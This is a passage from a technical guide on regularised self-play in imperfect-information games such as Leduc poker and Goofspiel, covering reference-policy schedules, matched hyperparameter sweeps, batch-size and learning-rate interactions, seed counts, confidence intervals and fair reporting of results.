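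The largest gaps are in the navigation games. In navigation rock-paper-scissors, the linear baseline learned nothing for about 7 million steps, while EMAgnet had converged by 2 million. The power-law baseline scored 0.500 with no variation between seeds. Maidment and colleagues traced the baselines' policies and found that strong early regularisation kept them forfeiting. Once it had decayed enough for the policies to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep them mixing, and they settled close to a single sign.

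Navigation makes the uniform reference much worse because the pull towards uniform play applies at every step. In the forfeit version of Kuhn poker, forfeiting loses two chips more than folding, so at α = 0.2 it gets only e^(−10), or 0.005%, as much probability as folding. In the navigation version, a random walk of four steps with five possible moves has an entropy of 4 log 5 = 6.4, while choosing evenly among the six routes to a marked square has an entropy of log 6 = 1.8. If the entropy bonus is summed over the whole walk, the random walk receives about 4.6α more, which outweighs the three chips lost by forfeiting once α exceeds about 0.65. Longer walks lower this threshold.

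These results are good evidence that a moving reference helps in small games with many useless actions, because the tuning budgets were equal and the final runs had 24 seeds. The paper's title refers to large games, but its largest underlying game is four-card Goofspiel. The sweep also gave EMAgnet an entropy bonus on top of the moving reference, so their effects are not fully separated.

### Which weights to keep

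On average, EMAgnet's reference policy was at least as good as its final policy in every game in the table, and significantly better in several. Averaging can also help when the reference is uniform. Straka and colleagues regularised towards uniform and kept a moving average of the weights only for use after training. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network beat the current one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. It was weaker at the start because the average still contained the untrained weights. Its advantage had shrunk to 32 points by iteration 39,000.

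A moving average of the network's weights requires storing one extra copy of the network, so it is worth saving in any run. A comparison of schedules should use a moving average for every method. Otherwise, a method that happens to produce an averaged network gets two chances at a good score, and some of its lead may come from averaging instead of regularisation.

### Choosing between the options

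| Option | What to tune | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant α, uniform reference | α | First runs, short budgets, equilibria close to uniform | Error proportional to α |
| Linear decay | Initial and final α, learning-rate decay | Small games with exact scores throughout training | Divergence near the end |
| Power-law decay | Initial α, C and k for α and for the learning rate | Long runs in large games | More settings, early instability |
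| Periodic reset of the reference | α, updates per round | Deterministic equilibria, noisy gradients | Slow if α is high, cycling if rounds are short |
| Moving average as reference | Penalty weight, τ | Many bad actions, long action sequences | Little evidence from large games |

A constant α is the best starting point because it shows whether the training loop works. If exploitability falls and then levels off, the remaining error is probably bias, and decaying α or using a better reference should help. If exploitability fluctuates or rises, the run is too noisy or unstable, and it should get a larger batch or smaller step size before any decay. Repeating the run with α halved distinguishes the two cases, since bias should fall by about half while noise should increase.

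The safest change to Yu and colleagues' failed decay schedule is to stop at a higher final value. In the simplified model, decaying α brings most of its benefit before α reaches ηL² and most of its risk after that. Researchers can't measure L or the effective η directly from a PPO run, but they can find the dangerous range by saving checkpoints throughout one decaying run and noting the α at which exact exploitability starts to rise.

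A reset or moving reference suits games where the required α is too low for stable training, though the evidence from larger games is mixed. Holeček and Lisý compared R-NaD with MMD, which used a fixed uniform reference. They trained an exploiter against each method to get a lower bound on NashConv. In 13-card Goofspiel, MMD's bound barely changed over the last third of training, from 0.741 to 0.732, while R-NaD's fell from 0.448 to 0.356. In a small version of Battleship, MMD was still improving and finished at 1.022, ahead of R-NaD at 1.155. They didn't tune MMD for either game, and a different α might have changed either result.

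The reference should stay fixed when a program keeps training during play, starting from the current position and assuming that the opponent has followed a known policy so far. Kubicek and colleagues tested this on rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies, starting from policies close to equilibrium. With a moving reference, the player gradually became an easily exploited best response to the assumed opponent, whereas with a fixed reference it stayed close to equilibrium. A moving reference removes the bias only when both players keep adapting to each other, as they do in self-play from the start of the game.

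## Setting up a matched hyperparameter sweep

The experiments by Yu and colleagues leave open whether NashPG would beat a well-tuned decay schedule. To settle a question like this, a researcher has to tune both methods equally hard. In a *matched sweep*, every method gets the same number of hyperparameter configurations, seeds and training steps, and comparably wide search ranges. (A seed fixes the random numbers a run uses, so running several seeds shows how much luck affects the result.)

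*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of single-player control tasks and Atari games, found that changing the tuning budget can materially change how algorithms rank.

### What has to be equal

The number of configurations matters because researchers report the best one. Even if two methods are identical, the best of 200 noisy results will usually look better than the best of 56. Lanier and colleagues gave EMAgnet 200 trials and PPO with a uniform reference 56 when they tested whether it helps to start some training games from positions midway through recorded games. This doesn't affect their main comparison, because each method got the same number of trials with and without the recorded positions. But the unequal budgets make their charts a poor guide to whether EMAgnet beats a uniform reference.

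Training length is hard to compare across papers. Rudolph and colleagues trained every method for 10 million environment steps, where a step is one move by one player. Yu and colleagues gave most games 250,000 updates, each on a fresh batch of 4,096 moves, for a total of about a billion steps. A method that learns quickly and then levels off could win at 10 million steps and lose at a billion. Rudolph and colleagues also used networks with three layers of 512 units, while Yu and colleagues used two layers of 64 for Leduc poker. Within a comparison, all methods should use the same network architecture and inputs.

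Search ranges should have similar ratios of highest to lowest value, but if they are very wide, few random draws will land near good values. Maidment and colleagues searched entropy coefficients from 0.0001 to 32, a span of 5.5 orders of magnitude. Rudolph and colleagues got their best average results between 0.05 and 0.2, where only 11% of random draws from Maidment's range land.

The centre of a range matters as much as its width, and it depends on earlier work. Rudolph and colleagues multiplied most defaults by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. For the entropy coefficient they started from 0.05, a value that had worked for MMD, instead of OpenSpiel's 0.01, so their range ran up to 0.4. With the same multipliers, a range centred on 0.01 would have stopped at 0.08 and missed most of the good region.

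Researchers should record where each default hyperparameter value came from and which game it was tuned on. If a method's best value is at the edge of its range, the range is too narrow, and researchers should extend it and give the other methods the same number of extra runs.

### What cannot be equal

Methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. Suppose a method works only when each of three hyperparameters falls in the middle third of its range. A random configuration works with probability 1/27, so a search of 50 random configurations has an 85% chance of finding at least one that works. If five hyperparameters must fall in the middle third, the chance drops to 19%.

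*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that new state-of-the-art algorithms often have more hyperparameters than the ones they replace, so an equal tuning budget tends to favour older, simpler methods. The problem is usually smaller than the raw counts suggest, because only a few hyperparameters tend to matter on a given task. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters. For one method with twelve, the top three typically accounted for about three quarters of the sensitivity. But the ones that mattered often changed from task to task, so it isn't safe to leave the others out of the sweep in advance.

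It is better to give every method the same number of configurations, state how many hyperparameters each method had, and plot the best exploitability after 10, 25 and 50 configurations. Giving complicated methods more configurations would give them more chances to do well by luck. If a method's curve is still falling at 50, the sweep has probably underestimated how well that method can perform.

Methods also differ greatly in how much computation they use per environment step. With its default settings, ESCHER trains its regret network on 5,000 batches of 2,048 samples after every 1,000 games. That is about 10,000 samples per game, so in a ten-move game the network trains on each move about a thousand times on average. PPO with its usual settings uses each move four times. If both methods get the same number of environment steps, ESCHER therefore does hundreds of times as much network training,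 while if both get the same number of hours, PPO plays far more games.

Comparing methods at equal steps is fairer when games are slow to simulate, and comparing them at equal hours is fairer when games are fast. A report can fix one budget and give the other for each method. Hours depend on the hardware and the code, as Rudolph and colleagues warn about their own timings, so it also helps to report the number of samples each network processed.

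### Which number is the batch

PPO alternates between playing and learning, and four settings control the cycle. In Lanier and colleagues' setup, the program plays 8 games side by side (the *parallel environments*) for 128 moves each (the *rollout length*), which gives a batch of 8 × 128 = 1,024 moves. The program then splits the batch into *minibatches*, typically four of 256 moves, and makes one gradient update on each. It goes through the whole batch four times (four *epochs*), so each batch produces 16 updates. A run of 10 million moves has about 9,800 batches and 156,000 updates.

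"Batch size" doesn't always mean this product. For NFSP it usually means the 128 stored moves in one gradient update, which corresponds to PPO's minibatch. ESCHER collects new data in whole games instead of moves, 1,000 at a time by default. A clear report gives the number of moves collected between policy changes, the number in each gradient update, and the total number of updates.

Different ways of enlarging a PPO batch have different side effects. Lengthening the rollout reduces the share of hands it cuts off. When a rollout ends in the middle of a hand, PPO uses the critic's estimate in place of the missing result. A Leduc hand has at most eight moves, so a rollout of 128 moves cuts off a small share of hands, while a rollout of 16 cuts off a large share. Adding parallel environments enlarges the batch without changing that share.

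A sweep over batch size also has to fix either the number of minibatches or their size. If a researcher quadruples the batch and keeps four minibatches, each gradient update is less noisy, but there are a quarter as many for the same amount of data. If the researcher keeps the minibatch size instead, the number of updates and the noise in each stay about the same, but the program makes more updates before it collects new hands, so the later updates use data from an older policy. More epochs have a similar effect. A result about "larger batches" can come from either design, so the report has to state which one it used.

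### How batch size shifts the best learning rate

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that raising the batch size has a very similar effect to lowering the learning rate. At a fixed number of moves, however, a larger batch also means fewer updates.

The simplified game from the previous section shows both effects. Each player picks a number, at equilibrium both pick zero, and regularisation of strength 0.2 pulls them towards it. Suppose both players start at 1, the noise in a single sample has variance 4, and every run gets 409,600 samples. The table gives the average squared distance from equilibrium at the end of each run.

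| Step size | Batch 64 (6,400 updates) | Batch 256 (1,600 updates) | Batch 1,024 (400 updates) | Batch 4,096 (100 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | **0.0020** | **0.0009** | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.0090 | 0.0022 | **0.0015** | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.0041 | **0.021** |

With small batches, noise causes most of the error and the lowest step size does best. With large batches, the players get too few updates, so the highest step size does best. If two papers proposed the same method under different names, with default step sizes of 0.0125 and 0.05, the first would look more than twice as good at a batch size of 256 and a hundred times worse at 1,024.

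Quadrupling the batch and the step size together raises the error only slightly at first, from 0.0009 to 0.0015, because both the noise and the progress depend mainly on the ratio of step size to batch size. But the next quadrupling raises the error to 0.021. The step size has a stability limit (0.38 here) that doesn't rise with the batch, and progress per update peaks at about half that limit. Real PPO runs follow this pattern only roughly, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients.

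Tuning the learning rate at a single batch size doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the reference is now at 1 for both players, so that the pull toward it biases the solution, and both players start there. At a batch size of 64, regularisation of 0.05 ends with an error of about 0.01, and regularisation of 0.2 ends with 0.04. At a batch size of 1,024, regularisation of 0.2 still reaches 0.04, but 0.05 can't get below 0.3 in 400 updates at any constant step size. The ranking reverses even though both settings use a good step size at each batch size. A larger batch allows weaker regularisation only if the number of updates stays the same, but when the number of moves is fixed, a larger batch means fewer updates.

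The best decay schedule shifts as well. How far a policy can move during training depends roughly on the sum of its learning rates, or equivalently on the average rate:

| Learning-rate schedule | Average, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|
| Constant | 100% |
| Linear to zero | 50% |
| 1 − ρ^0.4 | 29% |
| (1 + 100ρ)^(−1) | 4.6% |

Here ρ is the fraction of training completed. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) lists the third schedule for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a single batch size of 256. The fourth is the power law from the previous section's comparison of schedules. From the same starting rate, the policy can move only about a twentieth as far under this schedule as under a constant rate. This may be fine with small batches, since there are many updates and the low final rate removes noise. With large batches, a power law needs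 a much higher starting rate, which may be unstable. Two schedules with the same starting rate are therefore not matched, and each needs its own search over starting rates.

Another option is to let the batch grow during training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* fitted a rule that sets the batch size after E environment steps to E^0.84/80, subject to a minimum. This gives about 1,400 after a million steps and 9,500 after ten million. On several Procgen games (procedurally generated video games), the rule consistently beat the usual fixed batch at the start and end of training, but sometimes not in the middle. There is also a theoretical reason to expect growing batches to help in multi-agent games. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which treats training a language model on human preferences as a two-player game, needs them to control gradient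 noise in its convergence proof.

### What published sweeps varied

| Study | Batch size | Learning-rate schedule | Regularisation schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | 128 to 8,192 moves | Decay always on | Constant |
| Maidment and colleagues | Not in the search | Constant, linear or power law | Constant, linear or power law |
| Lanier and colleagues | 1,024 moves | Decay on or off | Decay on or off for the uniform reference |
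| Yu and colleagues, Kuhn poker decay test | 4,096 moves | Constant or linear to zero | Linear from two starting values |

The first study varied the batch while keeping the schedules fixed, and the others did the reverse. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), an older paper from the work that led to R-NaD, tried six final values for a decaying regularisation strength on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. It used one large batch size and one learning-rate schedule, from 0.01 down to 0.00001.

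Two smaller sweeps varied batch size and other settings, but neither separates their effects. For Kuhn poker, *AlphaExploitem* tried four combinations of batch size, learning rate and episode length, while a full cross would take eight even with only two values of each. *DiffNash* (2026), on games with continuous actions, changed one setting at a time from its defaults. Doubling one of its batch sizes from 256 to 512 raised exploitability by 25.9%, but the other settings, including the learning rate, stayed at values chosen for the smaller batch. The larger batch may only have needed a different learning rate.

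None of these sweeps crosses several batch sizes with several schedules. For instance, the conclusion that tuned decay is stable on Kuhn poker comes from a search that used a fixed batch size.

### Grid, random or Bayesian search

A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Its results are easy to read, but the number of configurations grows quickly. Three values for each of eight hyperparameters make 6,561 configurations. A grid also wastes runs when only a few hyperparameters matter. For example, if only the learning rate matters, a seven-by-seven grid over the learning rate and one other hyperparameter tests seven learning rates, while 49 random configurations test 49.

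Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to focus most of its runs on promising regions. In tests on robotics simulations and Procgen games, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that automated search tools matched or beat hand-tuned grid search with less than a twelfth of the budget. Such tools are the best choice for finding each method's best result, as long as every method uses the same tool.

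Hyperparameter optimisers are a poor choice for studying interactions. An optimiser that finds good results early with small batches will rarely return to large ones, so the comparison between batch sizes rests on very uneven samples. The share of configurations that work is also uninformative, because the optimiser avoids bad ones. To study batch size and schedules, the sensible design is a grid over those factors, with random draws for everything else.

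### A worked sweep on Leduc poker

The sweep below compares NashPG to PPO with a uniform reference, which would answer the previous section's open question about decay. Both methods use the same network and 10 million moves per run on OpenSpiel's Leduc poker (936 information states).

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 512, 2,048 and 8,192 moves |
| Learning rate | Constant, linear decay to a tenth, power-law decay to a tenth |
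| Regularisation strength | Constant, linear decay to a tenth |
| Random in each configuration | Starting learning rate (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²), starting strength (0.01 to 1) |
| Random, NashPG only | Number of reference updates (5 to 25) |

The sweep keeps the rollout length at 32 moves and varies the batch size by running 16, 64 or 256 parallel environments. With four minibatches and four epochs throughout, the three batch sizes give about 312,000, 78,000 and 20,000 gradient updates.

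The power law is (1 + 100ρ)^(−0.5), which ends at almost exactly a tenth of its starting value, like the linear schedule. Comparing the two shapes over the same range tests the idea from Straka and colleagues that range matters more than shape. The average rate is still 55% of the starting rate for the linear schedule and 18% for the power law, so the sweep needs to cover three orders of magnitude of starting rates.

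NashPG's reference updates should come after a fixed number of moves, not a fixed number of batches. Otherwise the largest batch size would get a sixteenth as many reference updates as the smallest, and the sweep would mix the effect of batch size with the effect of update frequency.

Three batch sizes, three learning-rate schedules and two regularisation schedules make 18 combinations per method. The number of random draws in each depends on how rare good settings are. If a good learning rate covers one of the three orders of magnitude, and a good strength covers 0.6 of two, then a tenth of all draws have both. Twelve draws would then miss the good region in 28% of the combinations, and 24 draws in 8%. With 24 draws the total is

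18 combinations × 24 draws × 3 seeds × 2 methods = 2,592 runs,

or 26 billion moves. Rudolph and colleagues needed about 49 CPU-hours per run on average, which would make 128,000 CPU-hours here, though Leduc poker with a smaller network should cost much less. A cheaper version drops the middle batch size and the linear learning rate, leaving 8 combinations per method and 1,152 runs. It can still show whether the ranking changes with the batch, but it can't compare the two decay shapes.

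Using the same 24 pairs of learning rate and strength in every combination makes the comparisons less noisy, because no combination gets an easier set of draws. The report should mention that NashPG has one more randomly drawn setting than PPO.

Three plots show the interactions:

- Exploitability as a colour map, with batch size on one axis and starting learning rate on the other, for each schedule and method. If the best region runs diagonally, the best rate rises with the batch. If it runs off the edge, the range was too narrow.
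- The best exploitability at each batch size, with one line per learning-rate schedule. Crossing lines mean that the best schedule depends on the batch.
- The difference between the two methods' best results at each batch size. If it changes sign, no single answer to "which method is better" holds for Leduc poker at this budget.

Redrawing the colour maps with the average learning rate instead of the starting rate is also useful. If the maps for the three schedules then look alike, the schedules differ mainly in how far they let the policy move, and the shape of the schedule matters little.

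### GARIP against R-NaD: defaults, best results and failures

Savcı ran one of the more careful comparisons of default and tuned settings. His method, GARIP, replaces R-NaD's periodic snapshot with a running average of the policy's past. He compared it with a simplified R-NaD that takes a new snapshot every K updates at constant strength, without DeepNash's schedule.

At default settings, GARIP's lead looks large. The scores are NashConv, and the Leduc runs use a table instead of a network:

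| Game | GARIP | R-NaD |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10×10 matrix game | 0.003 | 0.094 |
| Random 12×6 matrix game | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.076 | 0.301 |
| Leduc poker | 0.074 | 0.227 |

R-NaD matched GARIP on the matrix games once Savcı tuned R-NaD's strength and K. In the Coin Game, the two performed equally well even with default settings. He concludes that GARIP ties with R-NaD when both are at their best. Reporting only the table above would have suggested a three- to thirty-fold improvement.

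The poker result is less settled. Savcı didn't tune R-NaD separately for his main poker comparison and expects that tuning would close much of the gap. But in a grid he ran on Leduc poker, no R-NaD configuration got below 0.1, while 64% of GARIP's did. R-NaD's best score, 0.24, came at the lowest strength and smallest K, and its scores rose steadily from there. Because that point is in a corner of the grid, R-NaD may do better outside it. The grid therefore doesn't establish either a tie or a real GARIP lead on Leduc poker.

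GARIP's main advantage is that it works with more hyperparameter settings. On a 5×5 grid of settings for the matrix games, 56% of GARIP's configurations converged, compared with 20% of R-NaD's. Median NashConv was 0.031 for GARIP and 0.332 for R-NaD. The share of configurations that converge is useful to anyone who can't do much tuning, since it estimates the chance that a reasonable guess will work.

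The share of runs that collapse depends heavily on the grid. In the Coin Game, Savcı counted a run as collapsed if a trained exploiter made a profit against its policy. In an earlier draft, GARIP collapsed in 7% of runs. He then noticed that R-NaD's grid included very old snapshots, while GARIP's had no equally slow averages. After he added two slower averaging rates, GARIP's collapse rate rose to 25%, against 32% for R-NaD, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. An even earlier test, with two seeds and a narrow grid, had pointed to the opposite conclusion about which method was more robust.

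Even careful matching of the grids involves a judgement. The natural common scale is the age of the reference policy, measured in updates. GARIP's average has a constant age, while R-NaD's snapshot ages from 0 to K before R-NaD replaces it. The table shows how often each method collapsed over 40 runs per cell, with R-NaD's K equal to the age of GARIP's average.

| Age of GARIP's reference, and R-NaD's K | GARIP | R-NaD |
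|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

On this scale the two methods differ little until the references get very old, where R-NaD does better. But R-NaD's reference is only K/2 updates old on average. Matching average ages instead pairs GARIP at 100 with R-NaD at K = 200, and the collapse rates are then 0% and 25%. Savcı argues that the maximum age causes the collapses and that people usually choose K without allowing for this, so GARIP has the safer default. That is a fair argument for using GARIP untuned. But "comparably wide ranges" can mean matching either maximum or average ages, and the choice can create or remove a lead.

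### One shared setting for every method

Many papers run every method with the same settings instead of tuning each one separately. Yu and colleagues used the same learning rate, rollout length, regularisation strength and most other PPO settings across methods. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), which compares single-player methods, argues for sharing settings because its methods have the same core and tuning each one separately could make the conclusions less robust. It chose one configuration by hand on a simulated walking robot, aiming for settings that worked well for all methods, and reused it for nearly all the other environments.

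Using the same settings for every method takes little compute and leaves little room for a researcher to favour one method through extra tuning. But it gives an advantage to whichever method suits those settings best, which is usually the one the researcher developed them with. In *AlphaExploitem*, a baseline for Leduc poker collapsed when it ran with the main agent's settings, and needed its own small sweep over entropy, learning rate and training steps. A baseline that does 20% worse than it could is much harder to notice than one that collapses.

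On abrupt Dark Hex, for example, Fan and Farina vary λ, the weight that controls how far ahead advantage estimates look. The table shows exact exploitability for three of their methods.

| λ | VRPO | PPO with a critic that sees hidden information | PPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.154 |
| 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.116 | 0.137 |

The last two methods look equally good at the common choice of λ = 0.95, but PPO with the better-informed critic is clearly ahead of the other at λ = 0. VRPO comes first in every row, so its lead doesn't depend on the shared value of λ. Checks like this are a good compromise between one shared setting and a full sweep. The researcher varies the few settings most likely to matter, for every method, and sees whether the ranking holds. Because each check varies only one setting, it can't reveal interactions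 like the one between batch size and learning rate.

If the budget allows only one setting per method on the larger game, tuning each method separately on a small game and carrying over its settings is fairer than using one shared setting for all methods. If a researcher does use a shared setting, choosing the one with the best average rank across all methods, instead of the one that is best for the new method, can reduce the bias. The result then supports a claim about that setting only, and a small lead is weak evidence that a method is better.

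## Choosing the winner and reporting the result

A sweep produces hundreds of scores for each method. The lowest one usually overstates how well the method performs, because a configuration can rank first through lucky seeds as well as good settings.

### The best of fifty

Suppose a researcher tries 50 configurations of a method and the settings make no difference, so that every configuration has a true exploitability of 0.20. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of three seeds has a standard deviation of 0.05/√3 = 0.029. The lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the centre, so the best three-seed mean will be about

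0.20 − 2.25 × 0.029 = 0.135.

With 700 configurations it will be about 0.11. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximisation bias.

In practice, configurations do differ. The table assumes that their true exploitabilities are also spread around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Average result | 50 configurations | 700 configurations |
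|---|---|---|
| Best three-seed mean in the sweep | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The same configuration on new seeds | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The truly best configuration | 0.09 | 0.04 |

New seeds remove the bias from the reported number, but the two columns still aren't comparable if one method had a longer search and so found better settings. Every method therefore needs the same number of configurations.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* measured the performance gap between tuning seeds and new seeds on single-player control tasks. In one test, evolutionary search tuned PPO on a single seed, and the chosen configuration had an average score of 71 during tuning and 341 on new seeds (lower is better). Random search scored 78 and 137. Tuning on three seeds nearly closed the gap for random search (88 and 99) but not for evolutionary search (76 and 381). Averaging over a few tuning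 seeds is therefore not enough to prevent a large gap.

The two sets of seeds are easy to keep apart. For example, *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offsets its tuning seeds by 100,000.

### From the sweep to the reported number

A sound procedure has three steps:

1. Run every configuration on a few tuning seeds and rank them by a score chosen in advance, such as mean final exploitability.
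2. Rerun each method's top five on ten new seeds and pick the best.
3. Run that configuration on a third set of seeds and report the result.

Rerunning five configurations gives another chance to a good one that had unlucky tuning seeds. The third set of seeds is needed because picking the best of the five reruns makes its result look better than it is. If all five have a true exploitability of 0.20, the lowest of their ten-seed means will average 0.18. Reporting all five configurations avoids this bias without extra runs.

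Maidment and colleagues reran the best of 700 configurations on 24 seeds but don't say whether these included the three tuning seeds. Even if they did, the bias would be small. In the example where all configurations are equally good, the reported mean would be 0.19 instead of 0.20.

Patterson and colleagues criticise the usual practice of tuning and then rerunning the winner, because the final interval ignores the chance that the sweep picked the wrong configuration. They propose *bootstrapping* the selection instead. A program resamples each configuration's runs, with repeats allowed, then picks the best configuration and records its score. Repeating this many times shows how much the tuned result depends on luck.

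This measures the spread well, but the recorded scores are still too low. With 50 equally good configurations and ten runs of each, the ordinary best mean would be about 0.164 and the bootstrapped one about 0.151, even further from the true 0.20. Scoring each pick only on the runs the draw left out would remove most of this bias.

Patterson and colleagues also advise against reporting the best-tuned result in most cases, since someone deploying a method often can't run a sweep. They make an exception when the goal is to solve a simulated environment, as it is in these games, but they count tuning as part of the computation a method requires. A sweep of 50 configurations with three seeds and 10 million steps per run uses 1.5 billion steps to find one policy that took 10 million steps to train.

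### How many seeds

The number of seeds depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose a researcher accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ. If both methods have standard deviation σ, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

seeds. With σ = 0.05, a difference of 0.05 takes 16 seeds per method and a difference of 0.02 takes 98. Ten seeds per method can reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more.

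The standard deviation has to come from a pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten pilot seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In one of its examples, an estimate 40% too low leads the researcher to run 7 seeds when the test needs 17.

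Too few seeds can also make identical methods look different. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups ran the same code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) got a similar result by splitting ten runs of one configuration in half.

Large comparison tables make this worse. Six methods have 15 pairings, so a table with five games allows 75 comparisons. At the 5% level, nearly four would look significant on average even if all the methods were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also suggests limiting the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which is less strict. Making fewer comparisons is better still, for instance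 by comparing the new method with each baseline but not the baselines with each other.

Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed, since shared luck then cancels out. This probably helps less in self-play than in their single-player examples, because even if two methods start from the same network and the same first deals, they soon play different hands.

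### Intervals

A 95% interval for a mean is usually the mean plus or minus t · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n scores. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.26 for ten and 2.07 for 24. With s = 0.05, the margins are 0.124, 0.036 and 0.021. A method with a mean exploitability of 0.10 on three seeds then has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, although exploitability can't be negative.

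Many plots show the *standard error*, s/√n, instead. With ten seeds, a band of one standard error on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only about two thirds of the time. Maidment and colleagues use 95% intervals in their table and standard errors in their plots, so the plotted bands are about half as wide as the table's intervals.

The t formula assumes scores are roughly bell-shaped. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling the runs thousands of times and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled means. However, a few runs may not cover the full range of outcomes. Colas and colleagues found that a bootstrap test on small samples gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

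Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals work well with as few as ten runs per game when pooling 26 Atari games, a total of 260 scores. For a single game with ten seeds, the t interval is safer.

Neither interval helps if the sample contains no failures. Suppose a method reaches 0.10 in 95% of runs and collapses to 1.0 in the rest, so its true mean is 0.145. Ten seeds have a 60% chance of containing no collapse, in which case the researcher would report about 0.10 with a very narrow interval. Patterson and colleagues saw this pattern with a standard single-player method and needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

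### Mean, median or interquartile mean

The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The table compares it with the mean and the median for two hypothetical methods with ten seeds each.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.90 | 0.183 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
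| Method B | 0.15 every time | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Method B has the better mean, but method A is better on the other two measures. Which matters more depends on whether the user can recognise a failed run. In Leduc poker, a researcher can score all ten policies exactly and discard the bad one, but in a game too large for exact scoring, the user might deploy it. The mean is therefore the better main number to report for a single game, as long as the paper also plots every run.

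Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for pooling scores from many tasks, partly because it ignores extreme scores, which can dominate an ordinary mean. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from those runs. The median score across games was so noisy that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs per game, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

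With only five games, however, the interquartile mean can leave out a whole game. Ten seeds per game give 50 scores, and the interquartile mean drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest. If a method does far worse on one game than on the others, all ten scores from that game are among those dropped.

### The spread over configurations

The best configuration shows what a method can do after a full sweep, while the scores of all the configurations indicate how hard that result is to find.

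Suppose 10% of method A's configurations reach an exploitability of 0.10, 60% of method B's reach 0.15, and all the others end at 0.50. The table gives the average true exploitability of the best configuration found by random search, ignoring seed noise.

| Configurations tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A paper that reports only the best of 50 configurations would lead a reader who can run only five to choose method A. A box plot of all configurations, or a plot of the share that falls below each exploitability level, would show that reader how the rest performed. The configurations should be drawn at random, not chosen by an optimiser.

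Rudolph and colleagues plot every tuning run and, separately, the seeds of each configuration. Both plots are useful because a wide box could mean either that settings matter a lot or that each setting gives erratic results.

### Final step, best checkpoint or average over training

Researchers also have to decide when in training to measure a method. The three invented learning curves below each win on a different measure.

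| Exploitability after | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 million steps | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 6 million steps | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 million steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 million steps | 0.20 | **0.10** | 0.13 |
| Best checkpoint | **0.08** | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average over training | 0.17 | 0.30 | **0.15** |

The average, equivalent to the area under the curve, favours fast learning. It suits a reader who doesn't know how long they can train, but it penalises slow methods that end up closer to equilibrium.

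Scoring a method by its best checkpoint favors unstable methods. A method whose exploitability swings between 0.05 and 0.25 scores 0.05, better than a method that settles at 0.10. In the matching-pennies run that spirals away from equilibrium, the best checkpoint is the untrained starting point, with an exploitability of 0.10.

In a small game, a researcher can save the best-scoring checkpoint and use it, so its score describes a real policy. In a game too large for exact scoring, such as Stratego, a user would have to keep the last network or choose a checkpoint using noisy scores from a trained exploiter. Tuning by exact exploitability also relies on information that isn't available in a large game. However, a researcher can carry hyperparameters from a small game such as Leduc poker to Stratego, which isn't possible with a checkpoint.

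Scoring methods in the same table with different measures is worse than using one imperfect measure for all of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the Atari method CURL looked better than an older method, DER, partly because CURL's reported scores used a maximum while DER's came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

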